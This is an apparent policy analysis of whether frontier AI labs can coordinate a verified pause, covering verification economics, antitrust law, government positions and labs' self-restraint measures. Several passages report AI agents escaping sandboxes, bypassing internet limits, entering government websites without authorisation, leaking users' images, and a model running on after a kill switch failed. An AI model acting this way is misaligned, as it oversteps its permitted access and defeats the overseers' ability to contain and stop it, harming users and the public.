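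A more dangerous race can also make the agreement harder to keep. If Gan uses the 80% risk from his own simulations instead of the milder figures behind his payoffs, the leader would rather keep waiting than return to the race. The follower knows this, so the leader's threat to restart the race doesn't deter it. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation then holds only until month 10.4.

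### The cost of building the tools late

Gan doesn't model a delay in developing verification, but his results show how one could affect a pause. If monitoring costs twice as much as in his main example, the two countries never agree to pause, so they can't use the pause to develop something cheaper. If it costs what he assumes, they have 18.9 months to halve the cost, which would extend the pause by nearly 13 months. Slow responses also shorten the agreement, by about four months for each of the first two months that the leader needs to restart. A plan for what to do when an inspector finds something could therefore help as much as a better sensor, and governments could write it now.

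Close rivals have the most to lose. A follower six months behind, with the same computing power as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement could start at Gan's main cost figure, but one could at half that cost. According to Amodei, the American labs are usually at least that close. They probably also learn from one another even faster than countries do. Gan's payoffs are for governments, so his dates don't apply to companies, but the same reasoning suggests that closely matched labs need cheap, fast checks before they can pause together.

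Scher and colleagues give another reason not to wait. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year as methods improve. At that rate, in a little over four years a 10²² FLOP training run could match one that uses 10²⁴ FLOP today. Verifiers would then have to monitor groups of chips a hundredth of the size, which is why the treaty Scher and colleagues propose limits research as well as training. Once a lab has trained a model that can do much of the work of AI research, a treaty would also have to control how people use it, which requires more intrusive checks.

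In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that most of the verification tools they surveyed needed years of research before anyone could use them. In August 2026 Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* still described the engineers working on such tools as a small group. The same month, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, included faster development of verification among its proposals to the US government. They are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, but argue that their preferred way of slowing it will be impossible later without preparation now.

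David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, wrote on 1 December in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty could still stop training today, but governments would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed shut. Until better tools let the data centres reopen for permitted work, a verified international pause would also cut off many of the customers who pay for the chips. A government or lab that might accept a stop to training could easily refuse a pause that did this.

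## Whether the labs are allowed to build it, and whether they should

Lab leaders usually cite antitrust law, the US government or China to explain why they can't arrange a joint pause themselves. Critics add that companies shouldn't be designing limits on themselves. These are real obstacles to signing a pause, but they don't necessarily stop a lab from preparing for one. A lab can fund research on verification, or let outsiders test their instruments in its data centres, without coordinating with its rivals.

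### Why rivals can't just agree to stop

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them whatever the justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example. If all the bakeries in a town agree to bake half as much bread, the price rises and customers have nowhere else to go. In a joint pause, competitors agree to stop developing and selling new models, so on paper it looks much like the bakers' agreement.

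Felstead (2026) compares the legal risk of the different versions of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare. The voluntary version carries little risk because it involves no agreement. A formal pausing agreement could be illegal per se. The mutual auditor version, in which each lab signs only with the auditor, is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

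Felstead points out that the commitments, notifications, verification and penalties that make a pause work would also prove to a court that an agreement exists. A vague pledge is therefore legally safer, but much less useful to a rival deciding whether to stop.

Safety may not be a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more willing to accept a pause triggered by a failed test, since the dangers of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the labs. A general agreement to go slower would be harder to defend, because it is closer to the engineers'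 claim that competition itself is the danger.

Even a lab that expected to win an antitrust case would have to consider years of litigation. Plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue regardless of the federal government's position.

The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's September essay. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class, arguing that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals slowing down together, but not to any company slowing down on its own.

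The plaintiffs say that the companies made their agreement largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the other three leaders endorsed it. That seems like weak evidence, since none of the leaders made a conditional pledge. But the plaintiffs also cite the July statement by lab employees, so signatures that might have helped the labs trust one another can now serve as evidence of a conspiracy. In November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

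A lab may run some risk even by making a conditional pledge that nobody accepts. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled an antitrust case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. On a public call with analysts, the company had in effect offered to end a price war if its only rival did the same. The FTC treated the offer itself as unlawful. A promise to delay a dangerous model is more sympathetic than a promise to stop cutting prices, but the two are similar enough to concern a cautious lawyer.

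In June Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Amodei has since argued against a pause as such. Felstead concludes that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against joining a pause even if someone solved verification.

### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei responded to the legal problem by asking the government for permission. He wrote that it would not need to take part in the labs' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

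Days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that no waiver was needed. OpenAI had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to disagree less than Lehane's remark suggests, because he was talking about cooperation on safety, which Bloomberg distinguished from an agreement to slow or halt development. Amodei's plan also included limits on the rate of progress, and he had described some forms of coordination as "legally challenging". Quite possibly, the labs need no waiver for their present talks but would need one to pause together.

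By October the request had grown, or someone else was asking for more. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

The phrase "moat-digging" came from FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who told an audience in September that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like a way for the big companies to keep others out. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes the positions of other officials. Stanley Woodward, then running the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already had room for cooperation on safety and said that anyone at a frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". The department was reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division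 under President Biden, also saw no need for an exemption, because the law does not prohibit legitimate safety work.

Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies reassured companies that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to cause antitrust trouble. According to Mondaq, this is a good model for sharing model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques. It is a poor model for discussing release dates, training budgets or the pace of development, which a pause agreement would cover. The Justice Department has therefore been encouraging about talks without saying a joint pause would be lawful.

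Most outside experts seem comfortable with that. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust specialists whether labs that agreed to slow down needed special protection. Hardly any wanted Congress to write an exemption, and the most common view was that agency guidance would be enough. One panellist recalled a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another argued that the engineers' case may prevent the agencies from weighing safety against competition. If so, guidance could make labs more comfortable discussing safety but do little to protect a pause.

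A lab that wanted more certainty could ask for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge their plans. Such a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states, though a court may find it persuasive. The division that issues these letters also keeps changing leaders. Its head left in February, Omeed Assefi was acting head in April, Woodward was in charge by September, and Trump has nominated Adam Candeub for the job. A company might hesitate to stake billions of dollars on the department's current intentions.

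The proposal that came closest to advancing in Congress was a narrow antitrust exemption from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. Bloomberg's source said that senators had added it to the annual defence bill, and Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, also reported that they had got it into the bill earlier in the year. Neither report shows that it became law. The exemption would have protected companies that discussed these dangers, but not an agreement to stop development.

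### What antitrust law leaves open

Section 1 applies to agreements, so it doesn't stop a lab from designing a verification method, paying a university to improve it or testing it on its own chips. Working on such tools with rivals is probably legal too. Mondaq expects current law to accommodate joint testing that is reasonably necessary for safety, and Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that labs have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The labs have also cooperated when they wanted to. In April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Assefi said only that the department monitored such things, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

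Joint work becomes riskier when labs discuss the terms of a pause. Engineers from five labs can design a way to count chips without revealing their training schedules, but they can't easily agree on a pause's start date or computing limit without disclosing their plans. Each lab could instead give its plans in confidence to an outside body, which would draft the terms without sharing those plans. This fits Mondaq's general advice to limit exchanges of sensitive information and leave each company to make its own decisions. The labs could then show the draft to the Justice Department before signing it.

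Besides antitrust, the law firm Holland & Knight's guide *AI Pacing Agreements* lists trade secrets, export controls and directors' duties to shareholders as legal concerns. Trade secrets affect building a mechanism as well as signing an agreement, because anyone testing a monitor in a working data centre may learn how the lab trains its models. Labs already use contracts to protect trade secrets when they work with suppliers and auditors, so this concern is more likely to slow such tests than to prevent them.

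### A government that wants to win

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution to the antitrust problem is a statute. If the law required every developer to stop when a model crossed a danger threshold, obeying it could not be a conspiracy, and no lab would have to go first. He also considers a statute the least likely solution in the near term, and the administration's reaction in September supports his view.

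Asked about Amodei's essay, President Trump said that people were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to TheWrap. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". Johnson's reasoning is the coordination reply applied to countries. Trump's remark goes further, because someone who cared only about winning would keep racing even if he were sure China had stopped.

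The administration has been less consistent in practice. In June it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. It lifted the controls by the end of the month, after lawmakers from both parties demanded to know their legal basis. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) also describes an executive order asking developers to submit new models for voluntary review up to 30 days before release. The administration objects to slowing the whole field but keeps for itself the power to hold back a particular model.

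Several bills would make a pause easier without requiring one. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would make the largest developers publish safety frameworks, submit to outside audits twice a year and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Those audits could provide some of the verification a pause would need. Another bill would require labs to keep the technical means to throttle or shut down a dangerous model. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further and want to ban superintelligence permanently. OpenAI supports the Obernolte–Trahan framework and was open to a Senate proposal for safeguards and federal testing. As of mid-November, Congress had not regulated frontier AI, but that may change, since Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections and Trump has said he is open to more guardrails.

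A court could also impose a pause. On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law, asking a judge to halt new models until safety measures catch up, according to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. The suit seems unlikely to succeed, but such an order would stop all five companies at once without any of them having to agree. Four of them are also defending themselves against another group, which accuses them of slowing down together.

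The US government can refuse a waiver, a statute or a treaty, but it has not forbidden anyone to work on verification, so a lab can still build a mechanism. Altman seems to have reached the same conclusion about the labs' planned standards body. Business Today reports that he told staff they would have to create it without relying on the government to lead.

### What China has said

On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day, as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. If the two governments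 can tell each other about accidents, they are less likely to mistake one for an attack, and they might also use the talks to discuss inspections, though neither has offered to slow down.

Chinese press reaction to Amodei's essay was hostile. The Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's People's Daily, called his plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in a commentary on the essay by the newsletter writer Alberto). A newspaper's view isn't the government's, but party newspapers rarely stray far from the government's position.

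The Global Times had some grounds for suspicion. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI", and he put agreement among democratic countries before agreement with authoritarian ones. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that he is asking China to accept second place. The order may be sensible for the American labs, which are easier to check, but it makes agreement with authoritarian countries harder.

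How much China's attitude matters to a pause among the American labs depends on how far behind the Chinese labs are. Alberto thinks they are too far back for pacing to threaten the West's lead, which would let the American labs pause for months at little risk. But TheWrap describes China as neck and neck with the United States, and if so, Chinese labs could take the lead during a pause of that length.

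China's absence doesn't stop an American lab from developing chip records, computing logs or power monitors, but it limits how well anyone can prepare those tools for use between countries. Chinese inspectors would want a say in the design, and export controls might restrict what an American company could show them.

### Whether companies should write their own limits

Even if the law allowed it and the government didn't mind, some critics would still say that the labs are the wrong people to do this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, but objects that he consistently asks for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making every lab adopt the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

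Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluator. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires bank supervisors and backs the requirement with heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn as much, he argues, the money comes from the funders who are invested in the company, and if they earn a fifth of that, they will eventually apply for a job there. He thinks the evaluators would end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm whose audits failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

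Other critics distrust the labs' motives more than their method. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to brand-name drug companies writing approval rules so expensive to meet that no generic drug could reach the market. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Lawmakers and some smaller technology companies had similar doubts about a waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

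Whether a limit protects the incumbents depends on whom it binds. Audits and licences cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so they favour the leaders. A cap on the very largest training runs favours smaller companies, because only the leaders are near it and everyone else can go on catching up. Critics are right to be wary of rules that the leading labs design, but a rule that slowed only those labs would be a poor way to protect them from competitors.

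The labs' defence is that they know things governments don't. Anthropic acknowledges that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical capacity to decide when a model is too dangerous to build. Government evaluators have already tested dozens of finished models, many before release, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter critical of the labs' cooperation. But officials know much less about what happens before a model is finished, such as how a lab divides its computing between projects or how much of its research its own models now do. An agreement to limit recursive self-improvement would depend on those facts.

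Outsiders designing verification tools have the same trouble, which is why Kimpson's tests used simulated data in one case and a single chip in the other. A lab could give these researchers real recordings from a large training run and perhaps invite them to look for ways to cheat.

Knowing the facts doesn't entitle a company to set the limit. Banks give regulators their accounts and argue with them about the rules, but they don't decide how much capital the law requires them to hold. Labs could similarly supply data, money and access while someone else chose the thresholds and published the results. Karpf's worry about salaries would remain unless the labs paid into a common fund that none of them controlled, under contracts that none could cancel after an unwelcome report. This still falls short of the government oversight he wants, but the federal government isn't offering that yet, and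 a future regulator would find the work easier if the tools already existed.

The table shows which activities each obstacle blocks.

| Obstacle | Signing a joint pause | Drafting its terms with rivals | Designing, funding and testing verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust law | Probably blocked, unless a statute or court order requires the pause | Risky if labs exchange their plans; safer through an outside body | Not blocked for a lab alone; probably safe for several together |
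| Trade secrets and duties to shareholders | Harder to justify to investors | Needs confidentiality rules | Slower, because testers need contracts |
| The US administration's opposition | No waiver, statute or treaty for now | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| China's absence | Blocks a worldwide pause; makes an American one worth less | Blocks only worldwide terms | Not blocked for domestic use; harder for use between countries |
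| Objection to company-written limits | Labs should not have the last word | Someone else should choose the thresholds | Not blocked if outsiders control the money and publish the results |

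## What the labs have built so far

Despite these obstacles, a lab can still hold itself back and help its rivals check on it. By early December 2026 the labs had done a fair amount to restrain themselves but much less to help rivals check on them. A delay that Anthropic imposes on itself, however strict, binds only Anthropic. Labs can restrain each other only if what one does depends on what another does, perhaps through a shared limit, a common verifier or a penalty for leaving an agreement.

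### Promises to pause before 2026

Three labs planned for pauses triggered by a model's capabilities well before this year's arguments about pausing. In 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from the same year, ruled out further development of a model that was still critically dangerous with the company's safeguards in place. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, called for putting a model on hold if it came close to a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready.

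In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese lab Zhipu. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own models, so a signatory had no way to tell whether another had reached the point where it should stop.

Anthropic and OpenAI later made their policies depend on what rivals do, but in a way that doesn't support a joint pause. Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, and from April 2025 OpenAI's allowed something similar. A careless rival could therefore release a lab from its promise, but the clauses didn't commit a lab to do more if its rivals were careful. Anthropic's February revision loosened its commitments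 further by exempting it from pausing when it lacks a significant lead.

### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic is the furthest along with embedded evaluators, which Amodei promised in September. It announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company aims to narrow the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself.

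Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of access for Anthropic's outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. Only METR has top-tier access, and Anthropic can't veto the views it publishes on the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

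METR's staff do not see customer data, communications with lawyers or, in general, the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it tries to share it when the need is great enough. The six evaluators are also walled off from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This is awkward for the mutual auditor version of coordinated pausing, in which all the labs trust the same outsider, because Anthropic wants to protect its secrets from outsiders who visit every lab. This separation within METR is a sensible compromise, since a separate team could work at each lab and METR could combine only their conclusions.

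The first results came on 5 November. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. This figure matters for a pause because it bears on how fast a lab would move if it cheated. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure about it.

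A rival therefore has to take METR's word for it, as it probably would if METR were checking a pause.

METR's judgment seems to be independent. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is only one disagreement, but it is some evidence against the fear that evaluators will tell the labs that host them what they want to hear.

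Six people may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to miss things because they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Krell is right about a general audit, but six people with access to the computing records could probably do the much narrower job of checking that a large training run hasn't started.

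The arrangement also depends on METR's finances and security. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it should be able to pay its staff for some time. It also disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator working inside several labs would be an attractive target for anyone seeking all their secrets.

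### Anthropic's wait and its delay

Anthropic's other measures limit its own work. Since November, when it trains a model that advances the frontier, it must wait 14 days before using that model for research on later models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every lab to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that an expert agency could extend.

A 14-day wait currently sets a lab back very little. If each new model makes research 20% faster than the last, a lab that keeps using the older model for 14 more days loses 2.8 days of work at the older model's speed, which the new model makes up in a little over two days. A wait of 60 to 90 days would set the lab back 10 to 15 days.

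The wait would matter much more if models could build their successors quickly. Each generation would have to wait before helping to make the next, so even if training were instant, a 14-day rule would allow at most 26 generations a year and a 90-day rule would allow four. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to the plan, reports that Amodei compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. He argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately, and says Anthropic may lengthen it. The argument is fair for runaway self-improvement, but it implies that the rule does little to slow progress now.

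Anthropic already accepts between a sixth and a quarter of the wait it wants for everyone, which is a rough measure of what it will do alone. The rest would apply only when its rivals had to wait too. Amodei asked for a law to require the longer wait, arguing that only a law can ensure that everyone complies. He could instead have made a conditional pledge to move from 14 days to 60 once, say, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same.

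The delay to pretraining is a bigger sacrifice. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers who had worked on capabilities moved to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were moving. Anthropic also says it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal.

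Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up some of the lost time, though by no means all. The delay to Anthropic's progress is therefore probably shorter than six weeks. Reassigning staff may restrain the company more than delaying the run, because engineers who are hardening computer systems in December are not preparing experiments for the January run. The effect will depend on how long the engineers stay on security work.

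Tech Trenches objects that outsiders saw neither the original start date nor the new one. The same objection applies to the number of engineers, the 18,000 issues and the share of research that continued, all of which are Anthropic's own claims. METR's six evaluators could check them, but METR published its November findings more than three weeks before Anthropic announced the delay. A statement from METR that pretraining had not begun would answer most of this objection without revealing anything Anthropic hadn't already announced.

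Anthropic has also held back one frontier model from full internal use and paused the general release of new models until it gets better at flagging misuse. Outsiders can check the release pause more easily than anything else the company has done, since customers would notice a new model. But the pause does little to slow research, because models withheld from the public can still be useful to Anthropic's staff.

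There was no clear sign that this frightened investors. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei published his essay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the shares had fallen below their initial price the week before, but the rise doesn't support the idea that a listed company can't announce a delay.

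### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has stopped work twice, both times after its own systems misbehaved. In August it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), the pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its post "Path to Astra" (September 2026).

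The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and at the end of the month it cancelled the release of its newest one, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Before the pause, agents had bypassed limits on their internet access, entered government websites without authorisation and leaked users' images. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026), reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

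It is not clear whether OpenAI has ended the pause, and Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish report on OpenAI's 30 November post, also describes its status as uncertain. A chart that OpenAI published on 22 November included GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model, both apparently newer than the one it cancelled. OpenAI may have trained them before the pause, after it or partly during it. A rival that wanted to match the pause would not have known how long to pause for.

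A rule for restarting would have prevented this. OpenAI named the work it was stopping and had a clear reason to stop, but only OpenAI can judge whether the condition "when we are confident" has been met. Announcing that the pause had ended, and which safeguards justified ending it, would have taken little effort and given other labs an example to copy.

Webtekno also notes that Anthropic insisted no incident had caused its delay, whereas OpenAI's pause followed a series of incidents. An incident makes a pause easier to believe, because outsiders can see why the company needed it. But a company that pauses only after incidents gives its rivals little reason to expect it to join a pause when none has occurred.

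In September, Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. OpenAI has also been more open about how much its own models speed up its research. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes evidence that OpenAI published in November as similar to METR's findings on Anthropic, though less alarming. Unlike METR's findings, OpenAI's evidence was self-reported.

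### Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese labs

Hassabis endorsed pacing in September, but Google kept releasing models. According to Freedom Bunker, a weak source, Google rolled out four frontier models in its Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on one index of coding agents. 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (September 2026) dates the Argon announcement to 30 September, which supports the general picture.

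Google's four releases in about five weeks may all have come from one training programme that began long before Hassabis endorsed anything, so they do not prove that Google was training faster. But a customer choosing between Anthropic, which has paused its releases, and Google, which has not, would see a practical difference. In September Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", which Amodei's waiting period is meant to slow.

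Meta has delayed a model unilaterally. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) reports that Zuckerberg cited the delay while suggesting that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed. According to Fladgate, he argued that labs already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. His position is consistent, since a lab that believes caution is in its own interest doesn't need to wait for its rivals. But Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that September that models had escaped their test environments, so those incentives had not been enough to prevent the escapes.

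SpaceXAI's main contribution is Musk's proposal that competing labs test one another's models before release. Rivals would have the skill and motivation to find faults and no wish to hide them, but they would also have an interest in exaggerating the faults and in learning how the other company's model works. An outside body could limit both problems by choosing the tests and reading the results first. The proposal deals with finished models, so it could support a joint rule on releases but not a pause in training.

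The leading Chinese labs are missing from most of what the American labs have done together this year. All six companies that signed the White House accord are American, and so are the three planning a standards body. Chinese labs are sometimes willing to sign international promises about dangerous models, as Zhipu did at Seoul, but that promise had no verifier.

### What the labs have signed together

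The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the oldest of the joint arrangements. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research, with money from companies and philanthropists. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Labs can use this agreement for one part of coordinated pausing, which is telling the others when a model fails a danger test. But the agreement covers only information, so a lab that hears about a rival's failed test remains free to carry on.

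The White House accord of 29 September is the broadest of this year's arrangements. The chief executives or presidents of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it with Trump. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* puts its length at 308 words on a single page. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities during training and use, give an internal team the power to verify its controls, submit to an independent external auditor and put a board committee in charge.

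AI Central objects that every signatory already had all of these, so the accord committed them to less than they had been demanding in public. It also suspects the signatories are writing the rules for everyone else, because the accord suggests its measures might later become law. Smaller developers would then have to build what the large ones already have. Trump called the document "morally binding", but it contains no penalty or deadline and names no auditor. The companies have since agreed to hire auditors by the end of December.

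Some people who worked on the labs' early safety policies hoped for a sequence like this, in which several companies adopt a practice and governments then find it easier to require. The accord is a weak restraint, but all five frontier labs signed it, including Meta and SpaceXAI, which are not part of the group planning the standards body. If each lab has an external auditor by January, five organisations will be able to learn whether a lab has stopped training. They would still need permission to tell the other labs, which the accord does not give them.

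An auditor may also attract attention from regulators. The FTC is investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies disclose and contain incidents. AI Central reports that the agency plans to demand information and testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Some lawyers might respond by advising labs to show their evaluators less, which would make those evaluators less useful for checking a pause.

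Ten AI companies signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" in November, along with the governments of Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, the French lab Mistral and the Canadian lab Cohere. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, follow common technical standards and shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed.

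The shutdown promise comes closest to a pause, since it commits companies to stopping something and mentions collective responses to new threats. But it has no agreed trigger and no clear means of enforcement, and it could also be hard to keep. Fladgate reports that on 20 September an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A lab that can't reliably stop one model would have trouble proving to its rivals that it had stopped all of its models.

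### The planned standards body

The most promising joint project is the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning. The idea began with Hassabis's July proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three labs' working group had met several times since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), a Hong Kong news report of 14 September. The next day OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

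Most other details come from people who spoke to The Information. Its 24 September article, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the working name, abbreviated as SAFA. The body does not seem to have launched by early December, so it cannot yet impose any requirements.

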